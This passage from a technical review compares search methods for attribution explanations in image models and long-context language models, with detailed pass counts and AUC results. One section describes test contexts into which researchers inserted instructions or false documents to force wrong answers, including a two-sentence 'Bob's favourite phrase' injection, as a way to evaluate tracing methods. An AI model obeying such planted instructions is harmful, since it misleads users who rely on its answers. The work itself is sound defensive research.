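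Using fewer regions can be a better way to save passes than a faster search. On COCO, greedy search with 50 regions took 2,549 passes and reached an insertion AUC of 0.520. PhaseWin with 100 regions took 2,853 passes and reached 0.514, with a worse deletion AUC as well. The same was true on LVIS. On RefCOCO, PhaseWin with 100 regions had a better insertion AUC than greedy search with 50 (0.738 compared with 0.728) but a worse deletion AUC, and it took 3,383 passes compared with 2,291. Finer regions may still make the map more readable.

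On Florence-2, PhaseWin saved only 14% of the passes on COCO and 8% on RefCOCO. Gu and colleagues attribute this to Florence-2's growing marginal gains, which make earlier gains poor predictors of later ones. The insertion AUC was almost the same as for greedy search, and the deletion AUC on COCO was better, at 0.047 compared with 0.055.

In the caption test, the program explained selected words in captions for 275 COCO images. The score used the average probability that the model gave those words. The 3B model was tested with more regions, which raised the number of passes in greedy search by 42% but left the number in PhaseWin almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues conclude that the number of passes PhaseWin needs depends mainly on how many features the model's decision relies on, not on the number of regions. The evidence is limited because the comparison changes both the model and the segmentation.

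### Changing the window size

A larger window lets PhaseWin consider more candidates before it starts a new scan, and a stricter exit rule changes how long each phase lasts. Gu and colleagues varied both settings in an object-level test. Insertion AUC rose steadily with the number of passes, approaching that of greedy search and slightly exceeding it when the most passes were allowed. They attribute the higher score to postponing regions, which can avoid a poor early choice.

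The test varied both settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the window. The two pass counts for Grounding DINO with 100 regions have the same limitation, because the exit tolerance fell from 0.025 to 0.01 when the window doubled. To reproduce a published speedup, a user therefore needs to know both settings and the number of regions.

### Ranking from both ends

LiMA, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, saves passes by filling the ranking from the top and the bottom at the same time. Each round has three steps:

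1. Score every unranked region together with the regions at the top of the ranking, and add the best one to the top.
2. Take the p unranked regions with the lowest scores as candidates for the bottom.
3. Score each candidate together with the regions already at the bottom, and add the one with the lowest score there.

Each round places two regions instead of one, so the pool shrinks twice as fast. Chen and colleagues give the number of sets scored as

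¼n² + ½n · p − ½p² + ½p

compared with ½n² + ½n for exhaustive greedy search. The cost is still quadratic, and the saving can't exceed a factor of about two however many regions there are.

They tested different values of p on ImageBind, a large model trained on several types of data, using ImageNet images divided into 49 regions. The second column gives the results of their formulas for 49 regions.

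| Search | Sets scored | Seconds per image | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive greedy | 1,225 | 32 | 0.810 | 0.126 |
| Both ends, p = 1 | 625 | 16 | 0.645 | 0.205 |
| Both ends, p = 4 | 692 | 18 | 0.730 | 0.131 |
| Both ends, p = 8 | 768 | 20 | 0.746 | 0.128 |
| Both ends, p = 12 | 828 | 22 | 0.752 | 0.127 |
| Both ends, p = 16 | 872 | 25 | 0.754 | 0.127 |

Chen and colleagues report a speedup of 1.6 times at p = 8, which agrees with the formula. At this setting, deletion AUC is almost unchanged, but insertion AUC falls by 0.064. LiMA recovers 81% of greedy search's advantage over RISE in insertion AUC and 93% in deletion AUC (RISE scores 0.470 and 0.153, respectively). Raising p from 8 to 16 makes the search take 25% longer and increases insertion AUC by only 0.008.

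The loss probably comes from regions that matter only in combination with others. Few regions are visible in the first rounds, so such a region has a small gain and can become a candidate for the bottom. A region placed there stays there, even if another region would later have made it valuable. PhaseWin can also miss such a region for a while, but the next global scan scores it again unless it has dropped out.

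Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε for the search from both ends, where ε shrinks as p increases. The proof requires a submodular score. Their score weights consistency (the sufficiency term) four times as heavily as collaboration (the necessity term), so the proof that rules out submodularity for equal weights doesn't apply. But they again assume that every added region contributes to the explanation, which is doubtful for real images.

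Gu and colleagues don't compare PhaseWin with the search from both ends. On CLIP ViT-L/14, PhaseWin halved the number of passes and lowered insertion AUC by 0.025, while on ImageBind the search from both ends lost 0.165 when it halved the running time. These results favour PhaseWin, but the two tests used different networks and different scores.

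## Starting from a better set, or searching without greedy steps

The faster searches described so far are meant to match exhaustive greedy search with fewer forward passes. Other methods can outperform it, either by starting greedy search from a better set or by using a search that doesn't commit to one region at a time.

### Why a ranking can miss the best set

Each prefix of a ranking contains all the shorter ones, but the best set of one size may not contain the best set of a smaller size. In the bicycle example, scored by sufficiency alone, the best single region is the road and the best pair is the two wheels, so no ranking can have both sets as prefixes.

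A complete ranking requires some compromise of this kind, but someone who only wants to highlight eight regions can search for the best set of eight directly. Trying every set isn't feasible, since 64 regions have about 4.4 billion subsets of that size. In July 2026, Gu and colleagues proposed two methods, CoPAIR and TRACE, for finding a good set with at most a few hundred forward passes. Each can return its set as the explanation or pass it to greedy search or PhaseWin, which then ranks the remaining regions.

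### CoPAIR

CoPAIR tests coarse groups of regions, because PhaseWin loses most to greedy search on images where the segmentation has split one piece of evidence into fragments. It has five steps:

1. Cluster the n regions by position into c groups. The experiments set c to about 2√n, so 64 regions form 16 groups of about four.
2. Show the network each group alone and keep the q groups with the highest sufficiency. With 16 groups, q is 14.
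3. Test every pair of these q groups.
4. Take the best pair as the candidate. If it beats the best single group by less than 0.05, take the single group instead, provided that group scores at least 0.1. If the candidate scores below 0.1, add one more group.
5. Rank the regions inside the candidate greedily, keep the shortest prefix that reaches 80% of the candidate's score, and release the other regions into the later search.

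The release step corrects some poor groupings. Suppose the head and sky of the dog photograph form one group, and the body and lawn form the other. The groups have sufficiency scores of 0.60 and 0.40, and the pair scores 0.90. Inside the pair, the head alone reaches 0.60 and the head and body together reach 0.80. This exceeds 80% of 0.90, so CoPAIR keeps the head and body and releases the lawn and sky. With the same groups, the two-stage search ranked the sky second. (The pair covers the whole picture only because the example is so small. In the experiments, the candidate could cover at most a fifth of it.)

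Testing pairs also finds the two bicycle wheels when they lie in different groups. It can still miss evidence that has an effect only when three groups are visible together.

Gu and colleagues give the cost of CoPAIR as c², but the steps above imply a smaller number:

c + q(q − 1)/2

For 64 regions, this takes 16 + 91 = 107 passes. Ranking about eight regions inside the candidate takes roughly 35 more, so the total is consistent with the reported average of 142 passes for one model.

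### TRACE

TRACE searches for a set of exactly k single regions. It uses the cross-entropy method, a general optimization technique that Reuven Rubinstein published in 1999. Every region i has a number θᵢ, which starts at zero and determines how often the region is drawn. One round works as follows:

1. Draw M sets of k regions. The program picks the regions of each set one by one, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to exp(θᵢ).
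2. Score every set by its sufficiency.
3. Keep the best fifth of the sets, and let pᵢ be the share of them that contain region i.
4. Move pᵢ slightly towards k/n, so that it is never exactly zero, and update θᵢ to 0.3 · θᵢ + 0.7 · log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

After R rounds, TRACE returns the highest-scoring set it has seen in any round. The standard settings are M = 32 and R = 5, with k = 8 for image classifiers and k = 10 for multimodal language models. The cost is therefore

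R · M = 160 forward passes

whatever the number of regions. It can be slightly lower because TRACE reuses the score of a set that it draws twice. A two-sided score would double the cost.

TRACE's sampling shifts quickly. In the first round with 64 regions, it keeps seven sets of eight regions each. By these formulas, a region in five of those sets becomes about 60 times as likely to be picked first in the next round as a region in none. But a region with no effect on the score has a 39% chance of being in none of the seven sets, and a moderately useful region can also be left out of them all by chance. TRACE can therefore nearly exclude a useful region after one round.

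Gu and colleagues estimate how often TRACE finds a set with at least 80% of the best possible score. If 0.5% of all sets of size k are that good, 160 random draws have a 55% chance of including one. If each round also multiplies the odds of drawing such a set by 1.5, the chance rises to 88%. Both the 0.5% and the factor of 1.5 are assumptions, so the calculation illustrates how TRACE could work but doesn't measure how well it does on real images.

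### Results on ImageNet

When greedy search continues from a set of r regions, it skips its first r rounds, which are the most expensive ones. With a two-sided score, the total is

passes to find the starting set + (n − r)(n − r + 1)

The table shows results for images that the classifier labelled correctly, with 64 regions requested. The rows for CLIP ViT-L/14 come from a smaller test on 100 images. The last column is the average two-sided score over all prefixes, calculated from the two AUCs with α = ½.

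| Model | Search | Passes | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Average two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Greedy | 4,112 | 0.839 | 0.108 | 0.865 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CoPAIR, then greedy | 3,653 | 0.865 | 0.125 | 0.870 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | TRACE, then greedy | 3,733 | 0.872 | 0.120 | 0.876 |
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy | 4,080 | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.811 |
| CLIP RN101 | CoPAIR, then greedy | 3,390 | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.815 |
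| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 3,580 | 0.685 | 0.072 | 0.807 |
| ResNet-101 | Greedy | 4,080 | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.855 |
| ResNet-101 | CoPAIR, then greedy | 3,650 | 0.839 | 0.145 | 0.847 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 3,730 | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.853 |

Insertion AUC rises in five of the six comparisons, by up to 0.036, and the search takes 9 to 17% fewer passes. Judging by the pass counts, the release step leaves only about five regions in the starting set. Greedy search still has to rank the rest, so the saving is modest.

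Deletion AUC gets worse in all six comparisons. One likely reason is that CoPAIR and TRACE choose their sets by sufficiency alone, while the greedy search here uses a two-sided score, as its roughly 4,100 passes show. Part of the gain in insertion AUC may come from switching to a score that favours insertion. The baselines don't include greedy search on sufficiency alone, which would be the natural control. On the average two-sided score, the better starting set gives a clear improvement only on CLIP ViT-L/14, and plain greedy search remains ahead on ResNet-101.

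Larger sets reduce the loss in deletion. In a test on 500 images with CLIP RN101, raising k from 8 to 20 lowered deletion AUC from 0.072 to 0.058 and left insertion AUC almost unchanged.

PhaseWin can gain more from a good start. On CLIP RN101, CoPAIR raises its insertion AUC from 0.569 to 0.669. This matches the score of plain greedy search while using 41% of the passes (1,670 instead of 4,080). Deletion AUC is again worse, at 0.078 compared with 0.050 for PhaseWin alone. On ResNet-101, CoPAIR raises PhaseWin's insertion AUC by only 0.010 and TRACE by 0.017.

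On the 100 images with CLIP ViT-L/14, Gu and colleagues also started greedy search from random sets of eight regions. Insertion AUC fell to about 0.826, so skipping the first rounds isn't enough to explain the improvement. They then varied how many sets TRACE draws:

| Sets per round | Rounds | Sets in total | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 0.846 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.841 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 0.854 |
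| 32 | 3 | 96 | 0.863 |
| 32 | 5 | 160 | 0.872 |
| 32 | 8 | 256 | 0.873 |
| 64 | 5 | 320 | 0.873 |

With one round, TRACE takes the best of 32 random sets, which already gives a higher insertion AUC than plain greedy search. In the rest of the table, the result depends mostly on the total number of sets and levels off at about 160 sets. No run draws all 160 sets at random in a single round, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shift in sampling contributes.

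The sets are not very stable. When TRACE looks for ten regions instead of eight, the top eight of the ten share only 46% of their regions with the original set. Gu and colleagues conclude that the best regions depend on k, the number of regions sought. Random sampling could also reduce the overlap, but they don't report how much two runs with the same k and different random draws overlap.

### False "yes" answers about objects

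POPE tests whether multimodal language models can tell if a certain object is in a picture, and RePOPE is a version with corrected labels. Models sometimes answer "yes" when the object isn't there. The search uses the probability of an answer's first token as the response. On POPE it explains the model's decision, and on RePOPE it looks for regions that support the correct answer.

The table gives insertion AUC, with the number of forward passes in brackets.

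| Test and model | Greedy | TRACE, then greedy | PhaseWin | TRACE, then PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.931 (4,148) | 0.935 (3,984) | 0.925 (2,239) | 0.930 (2,098) |
| POPE, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.915 (4,255) | 0.917 (4,102) | 0.909 (1,543) | 0.910 (1,434) |
| RePOPE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.806 (4,092) | 0.805 (3,878) | 0.778 (2,061) | 0.781 (1,931) |
| RePOPE, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.768 (4,241) | 0.786 (3,994) | 0.749 (1,708) | 0.762 (1,458) |

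These results are better evidence that greedy search can be beaten, because insertion improves without making deletion worse. In three of the four rows, TRACE followed by greedy search has a better insertion AUC and a better deletion AUC than greedy search alone, with 4 to 6% fewer passes. The exception is Qwen on RePOPE, where the combination is slightly worse on both. The gains are small, at most 0.018, and Gu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They acknowledge that TRACE's results vary between runs, but they used a single random seed.

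### What counts as a repair

The repair experiment uses the set without ranking the other regions. It starts with questions that the model got wrong, 270 for Qwen and 300 for LLaVA. A case counts as repaired if the model answers correctly when shown only the selected regions. TRACE repaired 255 cases for Qwen (94.44%) and 288 for LLaVA (96.00%), while CoPAIR repaired 84.44% for Qwen and 82.67% for LLaVA.

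Gu and colleagues compare these rates with those of two gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++, which repaired between 68% and 73%. Those methods produce rankings, so the program tries one prefix of the ranking after another and counts a repair if any prefix gives the correct answer. TRACE has a higher repair rate even though it can try only one set.

But TRACE has already tried about 160 sets by then and returns the one that gives the correct answer the highest probability. Its repair rate therefore measures roughly how often at least one of those sets makes the model answer correctly. The experiment doesn't compare this rate with that of the best of 160 random sets, which would be useful. The search also needs the correct answer in advance. It can help a developer find out which parts of a picture led the model to a wrong answer, but it can't correct answers for a user who doesn't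 know whether they are wrong.

When it could try every prefix of its ranking, greedy search repaired 99.26% of cases for Qwen and 99.33% for LLaVA, more than TRACE did. It needed 4,092 passes per case for Qwen, while TRACE needed 165. For this task, giving up the complete ranking therefore reduces the number of passes by a factor of 25 and lowers the share of repaired cases by about five percentage points. TRACE took about 16 seconds per case on Qwen and 22 on LLaVA.

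### Beam search

Researchers had looked for alternatives to a single greedy path several years earlier. Beam search keeps B partial rankings at once. At each step, it tries every possible next region for each ranking and keeps the B best results. With B = 1, this is exhaustive greedy search.

In the bicycle example, B = 2 is enough to avoid starting with the road. After the first step, the search keeps the road (0.30) and one wheel (0.10). At the second step, the road followed by a wheel totals 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, while one wheel followed by the other totals 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00. The wheels therefore come first in the final ranking, and insertion AUC rises from 0.52 to 0.63.

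Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, applied beam search to texts. They asked why researchers design explanation methods by other principles and then grade them with a measure that a search could optimize directly. Their measure is comprehensiveness (how far the response falls, on average, as words are removed in ranked order) minus sufficiency (how far the response stays below its full value, on average, as words are added in that order). The full response cancels out, so the measure equals insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, apart from how the endpoints are treated. Maximizing it is the same as maximizing the average two-sided score with equal weights.

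They tested the search on a sentiment classifier, using sentences with an average of 19 words. Greedy search (B = 1) scored 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per sentence, and beam search with B = 100 scored 0.720 in 4.37 seconds. LIME, the best of the other methods, scored 0.649 in 4.75 seconds. Greedy search achieved about two thirds of beam search's lead over LIME in a tenth of the time. The next larger beam scored 0.711 in 0.77 seconds, which is most of the improvement from greedy search to B = 100. Converted to the average two-sided score, that full improvement is about 0.012, close to the 0.011 that TRACE gained on CLIP ViT-L/14.

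A ranking that optimizes one measure could do worse on others, so Zhou and Shah checked how many words they had to remove, in ranked order, before the classifier changed its decision. They had to remove 25.2% of the words with beam search and 28.1% with LIME. They also trained classifiers on altered texts with random labels, so that only certain inserted or replaced words revealed the label. Beam search and LIME both found single inserted words perfectly. When whole sentences were inserted, beam search did better than LIME if only one class had an insertion and worse if both did. A higher score on the target measure therefore didn't always mean that a method identified the important words better.

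Beam search can also look for small sets instead of rankings. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided pictures into 49 square patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches that give at least 90% of the response to the whole picture but fall below that if any patch is removed. The search kept 3 or 15 sets at a time and extended them one patch at a time, trying the 15 most promising patches on an existing attribution map for each set. Reaching ten patches would take about 400 passes with 3 sets and about 2,000 with 15, compared with 445 for greedy search on sufficiency alone.

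Beam search found such a set with ten patches or fewer for about 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The gradient-based maps of Grad-CAM and I-GOS found one for only about 50%. Beam search's proportion was about the same at every beam width tested, which suggests that following more sets in parallel did little to make the explanations smaller.

The wider beam did find more alternatives. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two explanations per image with no shared patches, and about five if two explanations may share one patch. These averages seem too high, because their breakdown lists only one non-overlapping explanation for 79% of the images and two for 15%, which would make the first average about 1.2. Still, some images, like the photograph with two dogs, clearly have several separate sets that are each sufficient. This may help explain why TRACE's sets overlap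 so little between values of k.

A single ranking can't show such alternatives. Shitole and colleagues instead drew a structured attention graph, which starts with three different sufficient sets and shows how the response falls as patches disappear from each. In a study, 60 students saw two partly hidden versions of a picture and had to predict which one the classifier would recognize with more confidence. Those with the graph took longer to answer but got 8.6 out of 10 questions right on average, compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS maps and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM maps.

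### Local search and tree search

Local search starts with a complete set and improves it by small changes. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) runs ten such searches in parallel for each text. Each search begins with a random set of words, proposes a similar, untried set, and switches to it only if the score improves. The method searches separately for each set size, so the sets don't have to be prefixes of one ranking.

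They gave every method the same budget, usually 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation, and tested them on six text datasets with the language model BERT. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, which draws sets at random and keeps the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short documents, removing the words that local search chose lowered the model's confidence by 72.8 percentage points on average, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME.

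More surprisingly, random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons when Hase and colleagues scored the chosen words by sufficiency. It also beat more elaborate searches that used gradients to choose the next set. These results make the missing comparison between TRACE and 160 random sets more important.

Hase and colleagues don't include plain greedy search among their main comparisons. It couldn't have finished on longer texts within their budget, since choosing 50 out of 100 words by sufficiency takes 3,775 passes. The experiment therefore shows that local search works well on a limited budget, but not that it beats greedy search when both can finish.

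Tree search also keeps several options open, and it can return to a partial set it had left. *Vysvětlitelnost modelů pro zpracování obrazu pomocí lokální selekce vlastností* (Halmazňa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Masaryk University, applies Monte Carlo tree search to connected groups of superpixels. The search extends partial sets at random, records the resulting scores, and spends more passes on branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. The thesis reports that this method had the highest insertion AUC on ImageNet-S, a collection of natural images, among the tested methods that need no access to the network's internals. Every explanation is a single connected area, which suits a tumour in a tissue sample but would exclude a set of two bicycle wheels that don't touch.

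## Hierarchical search over long texts

Language models often answer questions from a long context, such as a scientific paper or a set of retrieved web pages. To check an answer, or to find out why it is wrong, a user needs to know which passages produced it. In 2024, for example, Google's AI-generated search summaries recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because the context included a joke from a Reddit thread. Researchers call the task of finding such passages context attribution or context traceback.

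The regions are sentences or passages, and the text already has a hierarchy of sections, paragraphs and sentences. As in EAGLE, the program keeps the wording of the answer fixed. The response f(S) is the probability that the model gives this answer when its context contains only the regions in S. The program can delete the other regions instead of overwriting them with a baseline value. A forward pass then takes less time when S contains less text, so the running time depends on the length of the text in each pass as well as the number of passes.

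### A context of 256 sentences

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each sentence in turn and records how much the response falls. This takes 257 passes for 256 sentences, including one on the complete context. The opposite test shows the model each sentence alone.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, look for the K regions that contribute most to an answer by repeated halving:

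1. Halve the context, then halve its parts, until there are more than K groups.
2. Score every group, keep the K groups with the highest scores, and delete the rest.
3. Halve every remaining group that has more than one region, and return to step 2. Stop when each of the K groups is a single region.

With K = 5, the search starts with 8 groups of 32 sentences. It keeps five and halves them into ten groups of 16. Each later round also has ten groups, with the group size falling to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. In total, the search scores 8 + 5 · 10 = 58 groups. HiPe and h-Shap keep every part that passes a threshold, whereas TracLLM always keeps K groups, so the user knows in advance how many groups it will score.

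The table compares the methods on this context. The last column gives the total number of sentences the model has to read across all contexts, which is a better guide to running time than the number of passes.

| Search | Forward passes | Sentences read |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence alone | 256 | 256 |
| Leave-one-out | 257 | 65,536 |
| Greedy selection of five sentences, sufficiency only | 1,270 | 3,800 |
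| Greedy selection of five sentences, two-sided score | 2,540 | 325,120 |
| Halving, each group alone | 58 | 566 |
| Halving, leaving out one group at a time | 64 | 5,148 |
| Halving, Shapley values from 20 random orders | 1,160 | 57,140 |

Halving cuts the number of passes for leave-one-out by a factor of four and the number of sentences processed by a factor of 13, because later rounds use only the text kept from earlier ones. But if the score tests each group alone, the model processes twice as much text with halving as it would by testing every sentence once. Greedy selection by sufficiency takes five times as many passes as leave-one-out, but the model processes far less text because no context has more than five sentences.

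Hierarchical Perturbation, the pruned search for images, also works on text. If the chunks overlap by half and are 64 sentences long at the start, the search takes a few dozen passes when only one sentence matters. If every chunk passes the test, the search hides 754 chunks, which takes about three times as many passes as leave-one-out. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) continues the refinement below the sentence, going from paragraphs to sentences, phrases and words.

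### How TracLLM scores a group

By default, TracLLM runs the halving search three times. One run scores each group alone, one uses leave-one-out, and one estimates Shapley values by adding the groups in 20 random orders. Each region receives the highest of its three scores, with the leave-one-out score counted double.

The Shapley estimate averages only the largest 20% of the 20 marginal gains. Suppose the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" depends on two sentences, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Each sentence has a large gain only when the other is already visible, so averaging all the gains would lower its score. In a test with five false documents, averaging only the largest gains raised the precision of the Shapley version from 0.78 to as much as 0.90.

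Wang and colleagues prove that halving with exact Shapley values finds all the relevant regions if the model gives the answer only when all of them are visible, or if any one of them is enough. The proof requires K to be at least the number of relevant regions. As in the proof for h-Shap, a group has a positive value exactly when it contains a relevant region. At most K groups contain one, so the search keeps all of those groups.

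The proof doesn't cover mixtures of the two situations. Suppose an answer requires two facts, and the context states the first fact twice, once right next to the second fact. The group with both facts is enough on its own, so the group with the other copy of the first fact has a value of zero, and the search may delete it. The experiments also estimate the values from 20 random orders instead of computing them exactly, which would require up to 1,024 passes per round for ten groups.

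### Finding inserted instructions and false documents

Wang and colleagues tampered with the contexts so that they would know which parts a method should name. In long documents, they inserted an instruction at five random places to make the model give a certain wrong answer, and they divided the text into passages of 100 words. In a second test, they added five false texts per question to a database from which the program retrieved 50 texts. Each method had to name the five passages or texts most responsible for the wrong answer. Precision is the share of the named passages or texts that had been tampered with, and recall is the share of those tampered with that the method named. Some instructions in the long documents ran across two passages, so there were about six passages to find, and naming only five kept recall below 1.

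The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and NQ (search questions). ContextCite fits a linear model to the responses on random subsets of the context.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | MuSiQue seconds | NQ precision and recall | NQ seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each region alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
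| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley, 5 orders (10 on NQ) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 | 0.89 | 304 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the hierarchy. Their accuracy is about the same, and halving makes the search 2.1 times as fast on NQ, with 50 texts, and 4.6 times as fast on MuSiQue, with about 112 passages per document. The search is 6.6 times as fast on NarrativeQA, with about 184 passages per document, and was 18 times as fast on a single context of 400 passages. These figures slightly understate the saving, because TracLLM's time also includes its two other searches.

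The amount of text read predicts these times well. If we count text as in the 256-sentence example, TracLLM should take 2.1 times as long as leave-one-out on MuSiQue and 1.3 times as long on NarrativeQA. The measured ratios are 2.1 and 1.4.

Testing each region alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM and took about a hundredth of the time, because each inserted text was enough by itself to produce the wrong answer. TracLLM did better with a single inserted instruction, where its recall was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for testing each region alone. The gap was larger in a test where one inserted sentence gave Bob's favourite phrase and a second told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase, so neither worked without the other. TracLLM's recall was then 0.95, compared with 0.14 for testing each region alone. This comparison doesn't include leave-one-out, which should also do well here because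 removing either sentence stops the attack.

TracLLM also identified the glue joke among 303 Reddit comments. For ordinary answers to NQ questions, a second language model judged that the top text supported the answer in 77% of cases.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same research group, replaces this kind of search with attention weights, the numbers inside the model that control how strongly each token draws on the others. When several texts could each produce the answer, attention spreads across them, so AttnTrace averages its scores over random subsets of the context. On HotpotQA, another question collection, it reached a precision and recall of 0.95 in about 10 seconds, compared with 0.80 in more than 100 seconds for TracLLM. It needs access to the model's internals, but a user can substitute an open model for a closed one.

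### AttriBoT

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep leave-one-out as the standard and try to reproduce its scores faster for models with 70 billion parameters. Their score for a sentence s is

score(s) = log p(answer | whole context) − log p(answer | context without s)

They combine four techniques:

- **Caching.** For every token, a language model computes internal values that depend only on earlier tokens. When the program removes sentence 100, it can reuse the stored values for the first 99.
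- **Hierarchy.** The program removes one paragraph at a time and keeps the paragraphs with the largest effect. It joins these into a shorter context and applies leave-one-out to their sentences.
- **Stand-in model.** A smaller model from the same family computes the probabilities of the large model's answer.
- **Pruning with a stand-in.** The small model scores all the sentences, and the large model rescores only the best ones.

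Each technique has its own cost formula. With |C| sentences in the context, H sentences per paragraph and a fraction β of the paragraphs kept, the hierarchy reduces the computation by a factor of

H(|C| − 1) / [(β²H + 1)|C| − βH − H]

For 256 sentences in 32 paragraphs of eight, the formulas give the following savings over plain leave-one-out:

| Technique | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| Caching | 2 times |
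| Hierarchy, keeping 4 paragraphs | 7.3 times |
| Stand-in with 8 billion parameters | 8.8 times |
| Stand-in with 1 billion parameters | 70 times |
| Pruning with the 8-billion stand-in, keeping 32 sentences | 7.7 times |

In practice, caching saved a factor of about 1.6, and it changes the scores only through rounding errors. The saving from the hierarchy approaches a factor of H for long contexts, but H was small in the experiments, where contexts had about four sentences per paragraph on HotpotQA, five on SQuAD 2.0, and three paragraphs per section on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Caching and the hierarchy together could therefore save a factor of about ten at most. Liu and colleagues report a total saving of more than 300 times, so most of it must come from the stand-in model.

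To measure accuracy, the AttriBoT paper uses a statistical test to find the sentences with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores, then uses mean average precision to measure how close to the top the faster method ranks them. AttriBoT matched the accuracy of ContextCite with several orders of magnitude less computation. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter stand-in had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the large model, compared with 0.88 for the 1-billion-parameter stand-in. Stand-ins from a different model family did somewhat worse. When accuracy was measured against sentences that people had marked as important in HotpotQA, using 300 times less computation than exact leave-one-out lowered mean average precision by only 10%.

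The hierarchy relies on the assumption that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. A few paragraphs with large effects can dominate such a correlation, so it is weak evidence that the assumption holds for paragraphs whose sentences interact.

Neither TracLLM nor AttriBoT was tested against exhaustive greedy search, although a limited comparison would have been practical. A complete two-sided ranking of 112 passages would take about 56 times as long as leave-one-out, or about three hours per answer at the speed of the MuSiQue test. But selecting only five passages would take about 16 minutes with the two-sided score and half a minute with sufficiency alone.

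### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose passages A and B both give the release date of a film. The model gives the correct date with probability 0.90 if it sees at least one of them, and 0.05 if it sees neither. Removing either passage alone leaves the probability at 0.90, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Testing each passage alone gives 0.90 for both, and their Shapley values are 0.425 each.

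Greedy search on sufficiency picks A first. B then adds nothing and ends up among the irrelevant passages. With the two-sided score and α = ½, A adds 0.425, and B adds another 0.425 because hiding both removes the date. But if a third passage also states the date, the second copy adds nothing, because the third is still visible when the first two are hidden. So after finding one copy, the search can't distinguish the others from irrelevant text.

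With AttriBoT's hierarchy, the result depends on where the two copies of a sentence are. If both are in the same paragraph, removing that paragraph has a large effect, so the search keeps it but then gives each sentence a score of zero. If they are in different paragraphs, each paragraph scores zero and the search may discard both. A close approximation of leave-one-out reproduces this failure, so Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the context first. The failure explains why leave-one-out had a precision of only 0.17 in the TracLLM test, where the context contained the same instruction five times.

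Such repetition is common. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for copies of the required facts in long documents with text, tables and charts. According to labels produced by a language model, the document repeated a required fact outside the location marked as evidence in 19.5% of the questions in their main sample. After a human review of the labels, they estimate 30 to 33%. For financial reports, the original labels gave 54%.

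They then tested what happens when a program hides only one copy of a fact. They selected facts with copies, gave four models six pages that always included a copy, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. For the text-only model, Qwen3-4B, 76% of these answers stayed correct when the program hid only the marked location, but 20% did when it hid all the known copies. For each of the four models, between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when the marked location was hidden but not when all the known copies were. Each model's percentages come from only 25 to 32 answers, but hiding random text of the same size had a much smaller effect.

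ContextCite divided the credit among the copies. The marked location received about a third of the score it would have had without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. This is a problem for someone tracing a false claim, who needs to find every copy. However, *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats low values for redundant documents as an advantage, because they reward writers for original material.

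Wang and colleagues do this by deleting the K regions that TracLLM finds and running it again until the answer changes. With ten inserted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.1 runs on average and reached a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80. Yuan and colleagues instead collect the copies before testing. A model writes down the fact in a passage, looks for other passages that might contain it, and checks whether each one states it. For the text-only model, hiding the whole set lowered the share of surviving answers from 76% to 32%. The share fell to 20% when people or the labelling model had identified the copies in advance. Hiding every block that contained a matching number or phrase lowered it to 8%, but removed three times as much of the page, and only 27% of the additional blocks were real copies.

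## Measuring the gap and the running time

Gu and colleagues report PhaseWin's largest speedup, a factor of 29, on pictures from the LVIS collection in which the detector Grounding DINO missed an object. Greedy search took 10,100 forward passes per picture and PhaseWin took 348, but greedy search ranked 100 regions and PhaseWin ranked 50. With 50 regions, greedy search would take about 2,550 passes. Halving the number of regions therefore accounts for a factor of 4.0, and the faster search accounts for the remaining factor of 7.3. On LVIS objects that the detector found, both searches ran on 50 regions, and PhaseWin reduced the number of passes from 2,545 to 466, a factor of 5.5.

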